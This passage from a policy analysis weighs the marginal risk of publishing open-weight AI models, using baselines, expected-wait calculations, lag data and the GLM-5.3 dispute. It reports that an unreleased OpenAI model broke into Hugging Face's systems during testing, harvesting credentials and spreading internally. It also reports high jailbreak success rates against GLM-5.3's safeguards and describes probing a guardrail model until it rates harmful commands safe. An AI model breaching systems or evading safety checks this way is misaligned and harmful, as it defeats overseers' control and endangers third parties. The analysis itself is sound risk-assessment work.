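One remedy is to compare every release with a baseline from the same date, so that earlier releases don't raise it for later ones. If the baseline in the example stays at 40 and the allowance at 5 points, the second release fails because it scores 48. An allowance of 35 points would stop only the ninth. But a fixed baseline becomes harder to reproduce as it ages. Researchers can't easily recreate the tools and habits of 2021, and defences have changed since then.

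A simpler rule is an absolute ceiling, under which developers don't publish any model that scores above 75 after tuning, whatever others have done. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) recommends setting thresholds to prevent unacceptable risks. It cites advice from the US standards agency NIST that developers should stop development and deployment when catastrophic risks are present, until they can manage those risks. Under Tse and colleagues' framework, a developer suspends a release that crosses a red line for a danger such as cyberattacks or biological threats. The framework's thresholds also depend on society's resilience, so a model too dangerous to publish one year might be acceptable later, once defences have improved.

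If the baseline model is below a risk threshold, a comparison can also indicate whether the new model is below it. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, it already treated one of its closed products, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. Wallace and colleagues instead used o3 as the baseline, which OpenAI had judged to be below High. A model weaker than o3 in biology is probably also below High, whereas a model weaker than ChatGPT Agent might not be.

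A budget would limit the total risk that open models add. Suppose a government decides that all open releases together may add at most $500 million a year to the expected harm from cyberattacks. If each release adds $60 million, eight releases add $480 million, and a ninth would exceed the limit unless better defences have reduced the harm from earlier models. Unlike a ceiling on scores, a budget also counts releases that make attacks cheaper without making the best agent any stronger. But a budget is much harder to run. Someone would have to track the risk added by developers in several countries, the first developers to publish would use up the shared allowance, and estimates of expected harm are far less certain than test scores.

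A ceiling is more practical, but critics can reply that it may forbid releases that add no risk. By the logic of marginal risk, they are right if, for example, a rival has already published weights that score 78 after tuning. Withholding a model that scores 76 would then deny people its benefits, while attackers could still use the stronger one.

It is hard to show that a release changes nothing, though. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that models can differ in ways their scores don't capture, such as how easy they are to fine-tune and run. An agent that scores 76 and runs on a laptop could do more harm than one that scores 78 and needs a data centre. An exception for followers also weakens the ceiling for everyone, because a developer who expects a rival to cross it has less reason to hold back. A reasonable compromise would allow an exception only after the rival has published its model,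 and only for a model that is no stronger after tuning and no easier to misuse than the rival's.

### Comparison clauses in company frameworks

OpenAI adopted an exception of this general kind in April 2025. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that field. OpenAI undertook to confirm rigorously that the risk had changed before doing so. It also set three conditions:

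- It judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that the provision drew criticism almost immediately. Its conditions are stricter than a promise to match rivals, but the first is a marginal-risk judgement made by the company that wants to release the model. A series of such adjustments could add up in the same way as the nine releases.

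The provision also fits open weights badly. It concerns the safeguards around a model, and people who download the weights can remove most of those safeguards. If a rival has already published a dangerous open model, a developer who publishes another has few ways to offer more protection, such as filtering the training data or limiting who can download the weights.

The same framework uses several other baselines. OpenAI tracks a danger only if people could not cause the same harm, at the same scale or cost, without frontier AI. It gives 2021 as an example of a comparison date. For AI self-improvement, it compares progress with 2024. In cybersecurity, the High level covers models that remove "existing bottlenecks" to large-scale attacks, but the framework gives no date for "existing." If other open agents have already removed those bottlenecks, an assessor might conclude that a new agent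 removes none. The Critical level avoids this problem because it describes what the model can do, regardless of other models.

OpenAI's policy covers a predictor that outsiders could turn into an agent. If the company plans to release the weights, the policy calls for fine-tuning the model during tests and treating the result as a lower bound on what the model could do in real use.

OpenAI is rewriting this framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that models were approaching or reaching the framework's Critical thresholds. An unreleased OpenAI model had also broken into Hugging Face's systems during testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI thinks the framework no longer fits the systems it is building. OpenAI still used the framework to classify Astra on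 1 September and doesn't seem to have published a replacement by early December, so the provision about rivals apparently remains in force.

OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* applies alongside the older one and is meant to satisfy Californian and European law. It keeps the 2021 comparison for biological and chemical weapons. It also commits OpenAI to an absolute rule: if the risk remaining after safeguards exceeds an acceptable level, the company won't deploy the model until further measures reduce that risk sufficiently. The newer framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while the older one starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

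Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of 2025, which OpenAI credits with influencing its own criteria, uses a test of whether a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out a catastrophic threat. Taken literally, the result depends on which model is released first, because once one open model enables an attack, a second can't uniquely enable the same attack. A predictor tuned into an agent would uniquely enable an attack only if attackers couldn't build an equally capable agent from something else.

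Tse and colleagues use the best closed models to decide how much testing an open model needs. An open model that exceeds them gets the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one well below them gets a simplified evaluation. This saves effort, but the best closed models keep improving. Now that Astra has reached the Critical level, an open model could be well below the best closed models and still do serious damage, so the developer would have to rely on the framework's red lines to stop its release.

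Companies can also reach different conclusions about similar models. *Beyond the binary*, a report from the European think tank CFG, gives an example from 2025. Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek released the weights of an updated R1 that outperformed Opus 4 on general benchmarks. CFG acknowledges that those benchmarks differ from Anthropic's risk tests, so the comparison doesn't prove that R1 was equally dangerous.

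Developers who use each other's models as baselines can also raise the risk together, because each decision can raise the baseline for the next. A closed developer could relax its safeguards because a rival has published similar weights, and an open developer could then publish a stronger model because attackers can get similar help from the closed model.

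## Whether a comparable open model would exist anyway

Even when a model beats the chosen baseline, its developer can argue that someone else will soon publish similar weights, so holding the model back would only delay the harm. Whether this is a good reason to publish depends on how long the delay would be and what counts as similar.

### Months of harm

Suppose an equally capable open model would appear L months after the planned release. From then on, attackers would have the capability whatever the developer had decided. The release therefore adds L months of harm, not all the harm that people ever do with the model. If the harm rate is a constant h per month, and E[L] is the expected wait, the marginal risk is

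M = h × E[L]

Say attackers would do 10 units of harm a month with the new model that they couldn't do without it. The developer thinks there is a 60% chance that a comparable open model will come out in 5 months and a 40% chance that it will take 18 months.

E[L] = 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 18 = 3 + 7.2 = 10.2 months

The marginal risk is 102 units. A critic who counted all the harm over ten years would get 1,200, nearly twelve times the correct figure. A developer who considered only the likelier wait of 5 months would get 50, less than half the correct figure, because most of the expected wait comes from the less likely but longer case. If there were also a 5% chance that nobody would publish an equal model within ten years, the expected wait would rise to 15.7 months and the marginal risk to 157 units.

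The argument also reduces the benefits attributable to a release. If the model does g units of good and h units of harm a month, and a replacement would do the same good, the net effect is (g − h) × E[L], where E[L] is the expected wait for the replacement in months. With g at 8 and h at 10, the net loss is 20.4 units for a wait of 10.2 months and 2 units for a wait of one month. A shorter wait reduces the net loss but can't turn it into a gain unless some of the benefits last longer than the harm.

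### Time to train the agent

A predictor-like model does little harm as an agent until someone trains it into one. Suppose this training takes A months after the planned release. Suppose also that, without the release, a comparable open model would come out L months after the planned date and take B months to train. Attackers would then have an agent in month A with the release, or an equal one in month L + B without it. The release therefore adds L + B − A months of harm, which equals L only if A and B are equal.

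Take L as 5 months and A as 4:

- If the replacement also needs 4 months of training, the release adds 5 months of harm.
- If better tools have cut the training time to 2 months by then, it adds 3.
- If the replacement is already an agent, it adds 1.
- If the replacement is harder to train and needs 7 months, it adds 8.

If the replacement is a ready-made agent that arrives in 3 months, attackers get it before anyone has finished training the predictor into an agent, so the release adds no harm. Most strong open models of 2026 are already agents, so B is often close to zero. In the earlier example, a predictor that takes 4 months to train would then add 6.2 expected months of harm instead of 10.2. This strengthens the case for releasing predictors, provided the ready-made agents are as capable as the one an outsider could train.

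### How far open models trail closed ones

The best measurements of delay compare open models with closed ones. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its first comparison of their hacking abilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that leading open models performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

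The lag was larger on long tasks. On 70 narrow tasks, such as working out what a compiled program does, GLM-5.2 matched closed models 4 months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one 5 months older. AISI also ran a simulated attack on a corporate network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In that test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost 7 months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a model 7 months older that had not been among the best at hacking.

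AISI treats the long simulations as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. This matters because further training is better at fixing the second problem. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so the lag after tuning could be shorter.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, got similar results for the same model. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) dates the release to 16 June, a few days earlier than some other accounts. It rates the model as equal to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability and to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in hacking. GLM-5.2 therefore lagged by about six months overall and four months in hacking.

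An open model that lags a closed one by only a few months can still be much less capable. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's tests, while Mythos Preview, a closed model Anthropic announced in April, scored 57.2%. AISI warned that its results didn't show whether open models would soon make the same jump as Mythos Preview.

Later estimates of the lag vary with the test. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on an index from the research organisation Epoch AI. On general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data to estimate a lag of about 4.4 months in the length of task that a model can complete. However, *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private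 ones and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

### From the lag to the wait

The argument needs L, the wait from one open release to the next open model that is at least as capable. None of the lags above is L. An outside trainer can't download a closed model, so an equally capable closed model doesn't replace an open one.

A model's lag behind closed models can be very different from the wait for an equally good open model, as Amazon's Ergo shows. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the time between the first public availability of a closed model with an equal or higher score and the release of the open model's weights. When Ergo's weights came out on 1 December, it was 175 days behind. But Moonshot AI had published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and that model scored higher, at 337 against Ergo's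 323. In general ability, the wait for an open model as good as Ergo was therefore zero. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind the closed models at its release, but Raschka still ranked it first among open models 29 days later, so the wait for an open model to match it was longer than for Ergo.

The lag is a reasonable guide to L when a company is considering publishing a model that matches the best closed ones, because other developers' open models would probably need several months to catch up. If the model only leads other open models, release dates are a more useful guide.

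| Leading open model | Weights public | Next open model at least as capable | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | Kimi K3, 27 July | 41 days |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July | GLM-5.3, late August to mid-September | 5 to 7 weeks |
| GLM-5.3 | Late August to mid-September | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 4 November | 7 to 10 weeks |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November | None by 3 December | At least 29 days |

The first two rows are based on hacking tests and the last two on general ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, and finished it in one of ten attempts. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (Raschka, 2026) dates the release of Kimi K3's weights to 27 July. GLM-5.3 then scored 84.5 on CyberGym, compared with 80.0 for Kimi K3, according to the *GLM-5.3* model card.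 GLM-5.3's release date is approximate because Z.ai announced the model in mid-August and held back full access for about two weeks.

The three completed waits average 47 days. At 10 units of harm a month, a 47-day wait means about 15 units, while a developer who mistakenly used AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months would get 40 to 70. Three waits in half a year are a small sample, and they all come from a period of unusually frequent releases. Each earlier model had also been published, and if those releases helped or pressed rivals to publish sooner, the waits would have been longer without them.

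For hacking, the wait after GLM-5.3 may also be longer than the table suggests. In late October, the security research firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) calls this the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. Kimi K3.1 Pro followed within days, but Moonshot AI had deliberately weakened that model's hacking skills.

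### What would replace a predictor

"Comparable" could mean equal knowledge, equal agency as released, or equal agency after tuning. For a predictor, the wait for a comparable open model can vary greatly depending on which meaning is used. The hypothetical predictor scored 10 for cyberattacks as released, below the best existing open model's 40, but 55 after tuning, above that model's 50.

Agency after tuning is the right measure for estimating what trained agents will do. By that measure, no replacement exists until someone publishes another model that outsiders can tune to 55. Comparing the models as released makes the release seem harmless, with no wait for a replacement, because an existing open model already scores 40 and the new one scores only 10.

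Equal knowledge is not enough to make two models comparable. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model and so have most of the same knowledge, but someone with GLM-5.2 would need a large training run to get an agent as good as GLM-5.3. Knowledge matters more for biological threats.

Nearly all the published lags and waits are for models as released. CAISI, for instance, tested GLM-5.2 without removing its trained refusals or training it further. Two models with equal scores may gain very different amounts from further training, so an assessor can't use these figures to determine L for a tuned predictor.

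Kimi K3.1 Pro may be more dangerous after tuning than its release score implies. Maier (2026) says in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it was built on the same base as Kimi K3 with much more RL. Before publishing the weights, Moonshot AI removed security data from the later stages of prediction training and from the RL environments. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, this lowered the model's score on Moonshot AI's own test of writing exploits from 90.5% to 81.0%. An outside trainer with suitable exercises could perhaps restore the lost ability. The model might then be a full replacement for GLM-5.3 for skilled attackers, but a weaker one for everybody else.

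The benefits of releasing a predictor like Scientist AI could, unusually, outlast the harm. Few developers are trying to build an honest estimator of probabilities, so people who want one might wait years for an open equivalent. Attackers who want an agent don't care whether it began as a predictor, so they may wait only weeks for another open model they can use. For example, if the benefits are 4 units a month for 24 months and the harm is 10 units a month for 2 months, the release does 96 units of good and 20 of harm.

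But the advantage depends on the tuned predictor being an ordinary agent. If Bengio is right that a good predictor can become a very capable agent, ordinary open models may take much longer to match the agent an outsider could make from it, and the harm would last longer too.

### Developers who cite each other

Every developer with a strong model can make the replacement argument, and together they may cause the outcome that each calls inevitable. In a hypothetical case, developer A publishes a model now, B publishes an equal one in a month, and C publishes another in two months. Nobody else would be ready for 20 months. The harm rate is again 10 units a month.

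If B and C will publish regardless, A's release adds one month of harm, or 10 units. B's and C's releases add nothing, because A's weights are already public, so the three margins add up to 10 units. But if all three developers had held back, attackers would have had to wait 20 months, so the releases together cause 200 units. Unlike the margins in the earlier series of nine releases, these fall short of the whole increase, by 190 units, because each margin assumes that the other two developers will publish anyway.

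A developer can fairly answer that it controls only its own release. If A withholds its model and the others publish, A prevents 10 units of harm and its users lose the model. That calculation is correct only if A's decision has no effect on B and C. Even a 10% chance that B and C would follow A's example raises the expected harm prevented to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 200 = 29 units, almost three times as much.

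Developers of open models choose what to publish and when. A researcher at Concordia AI said Z.ai was the first Chinese lab they knew of to publicly justify delaying a release of weights on safety grounds (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026). Two months later, Moonshot AI announced that it had reduced its own model's hacking ability. Both decisions are hard to reconcile with the idea that competition leaves developers no choice, though they don't prove that one company influenced the other.

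Nathan Lambert, in a passage that traeai reproduces, called GLM-5.3 a step towards the "inevitable proliferation" of very strong hacking abilities. Some evidence supports that forecast. Anthropic expected the abilities of Mythos Preview to spread, and within five months Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that an open model could also build complete exploits by itself. Anthropic sells closed models and has a commercial interest in the subject, but CAISI's view that GLM-5.3 is the most cyber-capable open model also supports the forecast. However, the forecast gives no date, and L depends on dates, because a year's delay can prevent a lot of harm.

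Which total to use depends on who is deciding. A government that could bind A, B and C should count the full 200 units, because its decision would change all three releases. If it could bind only A, it should use the same total as A, adjusted for any change it could negotiate in the other releases. The US government, for example, can regulate Amazon but has no direct authority over what Z.ai publishes in Beijing.

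### Faster rivals and scarcer chips

Publishing a model can also make later models arrive sooner. Rivals can study its design, train on its outputs or start from its weights, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. Suppose a release makes the next generation arrive 2 months sooner, and that generation does 30 units of harm a month. The release then adds 60 units to its own 102. The simple formula omits these 60 units because it assumes the release doesn't affect when the replacement arrives.

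This effect is hard to measure. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 and Moonshot AI built Kimi K3.1 Pro, each on its own earlier base model, so neither needed a rival's weights. Kimi K3 came out only six weeks after GLM-5.2, too soon for Moonshot AI to have copied much from it. Smaller companies probably gain more from other people's weights, but they are less likely to publish the leading model. Competitive pressure may matter more than copying, but it can't be measured from release dates.

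Open models could also be released less often. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Chinese developers had used overseas data centres to access chips they couldn't import. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot AI expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that access entirely.

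Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Access to chips is a plausible chokepoint because it affects models that haven't been trained yet. The effect would be delayed, since developers can still publish models they have already trained.

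If the rule changed the chances in the first example to 30% for a 5-month wait and 70% for an 18-month wait, the expected wait would rise from 10.2 to 14.1 months, and the marginal risk from 102 to 141 units. A developer that relies on the release dates of summer 2026 could therefore underestimate the harm of publishing in 2027. The lag has also varied in the past. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by 4 to 14 months since 2023.

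### The number and spread of open developers

Defenders of the replacement argument can reply that too many developers publish weights for any one rule or decision to stop the supply. *Red Lines* (June 2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers of highly capable open models. PulseAugur's *Open AI Models Lag Frontier Closed Models, Benchmarks Debated* lists new open models from five developers in a single month, including Google's Gemma 4.

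Open models also come from several countries. Amazon's Ergo is American, and The Next Web reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026) that Paris-based Mistral had released the weights of its own large model in late October. The chip rule doesn't target either company. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

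Additional developers raise the chance of a comparable model most when they don't all face the same obstacle. Suppose each of nine developers has a 20% chance of publishing one within five months. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − 0.8⁹, or 87%. If there is also a 30% chance of a rule that stops every Chinese developer, and all nine are Chinese, the probability falls to 61%. If two of the nine are instead in the United States and France, it is 71%, which is still well short of certain.

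Raschka puts the best American open model about three months behind the best Chinese one. If Chinese releases stopped, Amazon might take around that long to match Kimi K3.1 Pro, assuming it kept up its pace and continued to publish weights. A developer with a rival outside China that close behind could plausibly argue that others would soon release a model like Ergo, but a developer well ahead of everyone outside China could not.

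The count should also include only developers who would publish the dangerous ability in question. If more developers follow Moonshot AI and remove security data, strong hacking agents could become scarcer even while general-purpose open models stay plentiful. Publishing a predictor that outsiders could easily train to attack software would then add an ability that other developers had chosen to leave out.

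## What open weights give defenders

A release that adds some harm can still be worthwhile if it does more good, and supporters of open weights argue that much of the good goes to defenders. Defenders include companies protecting their own systems, researchers studying how models go wrong, and people who want a check on other AI agents. Their benefit from a particular release depends on what kind of model they need and whether they need their own copy of the weights.

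| Benefit | Kind of model needed | Would supervised access be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Security work on one's own systems | Mostly an agent | Often, unless the data is secret or the provider's filters block the work |
| Safety research that needs the weights | Whichever kind the researchers are studying | Only for teams the developer accepts |
| Independence from a few suppliers | Usually an agent | No |
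| Predictors used as checks on other agents | A predictor | For most users |

### An investigation that closed models blocked

The best-known case of the first benefit is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the attack began when a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's processing machines. The intruder, an autonomous AI agent, then collected passwords and other credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend.

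Hugging Face wanted its own AI agents to reconstruct an attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. Its staff first tried closed models through commercial APIs, but the requests contained large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' filters blocked them because they couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials in it, inside the company.

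OpenAI later identified one of its own unreleased models as the intruder. In Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that safety requires "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The company was more cautious in its original account, where it advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident and said the breach was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

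The case supports having some capable open model available, but it is weaker support for publishing each stronger one. GLM-5.2 was already public, so a later release would have helped only to the extent that it did the job better. The work required an agent that could read steadily through logs, which is a different skill from breaking into software, so Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose hacking ability Moonshot AI deliberately reduced, might have done just as well. Even a predictor could have done part of the job, with an ordinary program feeding it one event at a time to get the probability that each was a decoy.

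### Research, independence and checks on agents

Some safety research requires direct access to a model's weights. AISI says this includes part of the work of its own Model Transparency team. Researchers may want to measure activity inside the network, or train the model further to see which safeguards survive. They need the weights of the kind of model they are studying. Someone studying how training produces goal-directedness would ideally have both a predictor and the agent made from it.

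Supervised access can support some of this work. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* ranks full-access audits, in which auditors can modify the model as well as prompt it, as one of the two most important techniques for managing open-weight risk. A developer could allow such work on a secure machine without publishing the weights. But outside researchers would need the developer's permission, and its strongest critics might not get it.

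Supervised access can't make customers independent of their supplier, because a supplier that supervises them can also cut them off. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, from DeepLearning.AI, gives an example from June 2026. The US government restricted Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended them, a day before Z.ai released GLM-5.2. A company that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever happens to the developer. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute makes the broader political argument that preventing a mass concentration of power is the clearest reason for open models, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article in *Media Monitor* (2026).

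The fourth benefit is the only one that specifically requires a predictor. If a company's agent proposed a command that would delete a database, a model like Scientist AI could act as a guardrail and block the command. Training the predictor into an agent would make it unsuitable as a guardrail, because it might then have goals that depend on which commands run.

Such a check is a predictor's most distinctive defensive use, but it depends least on open weights because most companies could use it through an API, although those with secret data would prefer a local copy. Publishing the weights would also let an attacker try thousands of wordings in private until the predictor rated a harmful command as safe, then use that wording against everyone who relied on the same check.

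### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

Defenders can also use agents to look for flaws before anyone attacks. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it opened a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* reports that Z.ai worked with security teams in China and that the oldest flaw dated from 1981.

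Reports differ on how serious the flaws were. SemiAnalysis describes 1,097 of them as medium to high severity, while Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that more than 1,000 were high or critical. Axios also credits the discoveries to Z.ai's GLM models in general, not just GLM-5.3.

Z.ai published this ledger about two weeks before it planned to release the weights. The flaws are good evidence that a capable agent helps defenders, but they don't show that defenders need to download it.

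Finding a flaw helps defenders only if someone fixes it. The best evidence on repairs comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April to give selected organisations access to its Mythos models for finding flaws in important software. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by early June. Anthropic also searches open-source software and lists the results in a public ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck reviewed the ledger in November and counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. By that count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws they knew about.

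The gap between findings and fixes was widening. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the ledger on 8 September and 2 November, and reports that Anthropic added 11,813 findings and recorded 15 more fixes between those dates. Some reports also waste maintainers' time. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess the other nine.

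VulnCheck's harshest comparison, 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings, is misleading because most of those findings are candidates that nobody outside Anthropic has checked. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that outside reviewers had examined 6,376 and confirmed 94% of them. The count also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out. By the end of November, confirmed fixes had risen to 629 out of 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). That is 12%, three times the earlier share, but most of the flaws still had no confirmed fix.

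The queue matters for open weights because attackers with a capable open agent could find the same flaws. The number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 to more than 1,600 in two months, which VulnCheck attributes to other people finding and fixing flaws while the reports waited. VulnCheck also traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had so far exploited two. But most entries reach the catalogue when a fix is available or close, so this count may miss flaws that are still in the queue.

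### When equal access favours defence

Suppose a system has k flaws that an attacker could use. The attacker finds each one with probability a, and defenders fix it first with probability f. If the flaws are independent, the attacker's chance of getting in is

P = 1 − (1 − a(1 − f))^k

The table uses invented numbers for a system with 20 flaws.

| Situation | Attacker finds a flaw (a) | Defenders fix it first (f) | Attacker gets in (P) |
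|---|---|---|---|
| Before either side has the agent | 2% | 50% | 18% |
| Both have it, repairs no faster | 10% | 50% | 64% |
| Both have it, repairs faster | 10% | 90% | 18% |
| Both have it, repairs much faster | 10% | 98% | 4% |

In the last three rows, both sides have the same agent, but the attacker's chance of success ranges from 4% to 64%. Equal access favours defenders only if it speeds up repairs enough to outweigh the attacker's better searching. The Glasswing figures suggest that many volunteer-run projects are closer to the second row than the fourth. A large company that controls its own software and can install a patch overnight may be in the fourth.

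The calculation also assumes that an attacker needs only one flaw. If the attacker has to get through three separately protected layers, with a 64% chance of getting through each, the overall chance of success falls to 26%. Layered security therefore gives defenders time to repair flaws, although it helps less if one stolen password opens all three layers.

Cheaper attempts help both attackers and defenders search for flaws, but defenders have more left to do after finding one. They still have to write a patch, check that it breaks nothing and get people to install it, while an attacker who finds a usable flaw has already done much of the work. Agents can help with the defenders' steps, but maintainers have to trust the result. On AISI's simulated corporate network, a full-length run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For $1,000, an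 attacker could make 11 attempts with either Opus model, 21 with GLM-5.2 or 840 with V4-Pro, though V4-Pro is the weakest of these models. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so real attempts would probably fail more often.

Biology is less favourable to defence on two of these three points. Repair is slow because a new vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it, and an AI agent can speed up only some of that. A single successful attack can also cause a catastrophe if the pathogen spreads from person to person. The third point does favour defence, because an attacker still has to do the laboratory work, which makes each attempt expensive.

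Defenders in biology are also easier to vet than defenders in cybersecurity. Almost every organisation with a computer has something to protect, so a vetting programme for cybersecurity will always miss many legitimate users. Far fewer people develop vaccines or track outbreaks, and most work for institutions that an AI developer can verify. Supervised access could preserve most of the defensive benefit in biology, so the case for publishing dangerous biological capability is weak. Current open models are not especially restrictive. For example, NIST reports that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the US models in its comparison.

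### The dispute over GLM-5.3

The public argument began before GLM-5.3 existed. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and about twenty other organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026). It concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of the weights and modified versions are hard to trace. It opposes a ban, arguing that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models with comparable abilities. It also argues that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

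Z.ai used a similar argument when it announced GLM-5.3 three weeks later, writing on X that a world with open attack surfaces "must also have an open shield". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded on 17 August with a post that linked to the model's launch page. He warned that open models with hacking skills near the best available would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. OpenAI had by then signed the open letter, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The two positions are compatible, because a company can consider a particular release dangerous and still oppose a general ban.

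On 29 September, Anthropic made the most detailed case against the release of GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious actors could do, but acknowledged that defenders could benefit from the same abilities.

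Nathan Lambert replied on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 in the more than a month since its weights were released. The Donweb blog's article *GLM-5.3* reports that he thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It also reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, close to Mythos Preview's 56.

Both sides have evidence for part of their case. The bypass rates show that Z.ai's safeguards were weak, but because the weights were published, even strong safeguards would only have delayed a skilled attacker. Fasano and colleagues compared GLM-5.3 with safeguarded Claude models, which doesn't establish how much the release helped someone who already had Kimi K3 or a way around a closed model's filters. Lambert's observation is evidence against an immediate wave of attacks, but it is weaker evidence about the longer term, because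 victims often discover break-ins late and may never learn which model the attacker used. Attackers were already using open tools by August, when Axios reported that the security firm Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

The letter's strongest point is that defenders need comparable models, and the Hugging Face case supports it. Restricted programmes can give defenders such models without also giving them to attackers, but it is unclear whether these programmes can reach enough defenders quickly enough to make publication unnecessary.

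All the main participants stand to gain from their own position. Nvidia sells the chips that run both open and closed models, and Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face build open models, according to The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*. Microsoft rents computing power to companies that want to run them. Z.ai sells subscriptions and API access, and a famous free model attracts customers to both. Anthropic and OpenAI sell closed models and would face fewer cheaper competitors if governments restricted open ones. David Sacks, a White House adviser, accused the leading closed labs in July of wanting the government to "eliminate their open source competition", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). These interests are a reason to check the claims, but they don't settle whether they are true. Anyone with the weights can reproduce Anthropic's tests, and Hugging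 Face gave enough detail for others to repeat its approach.

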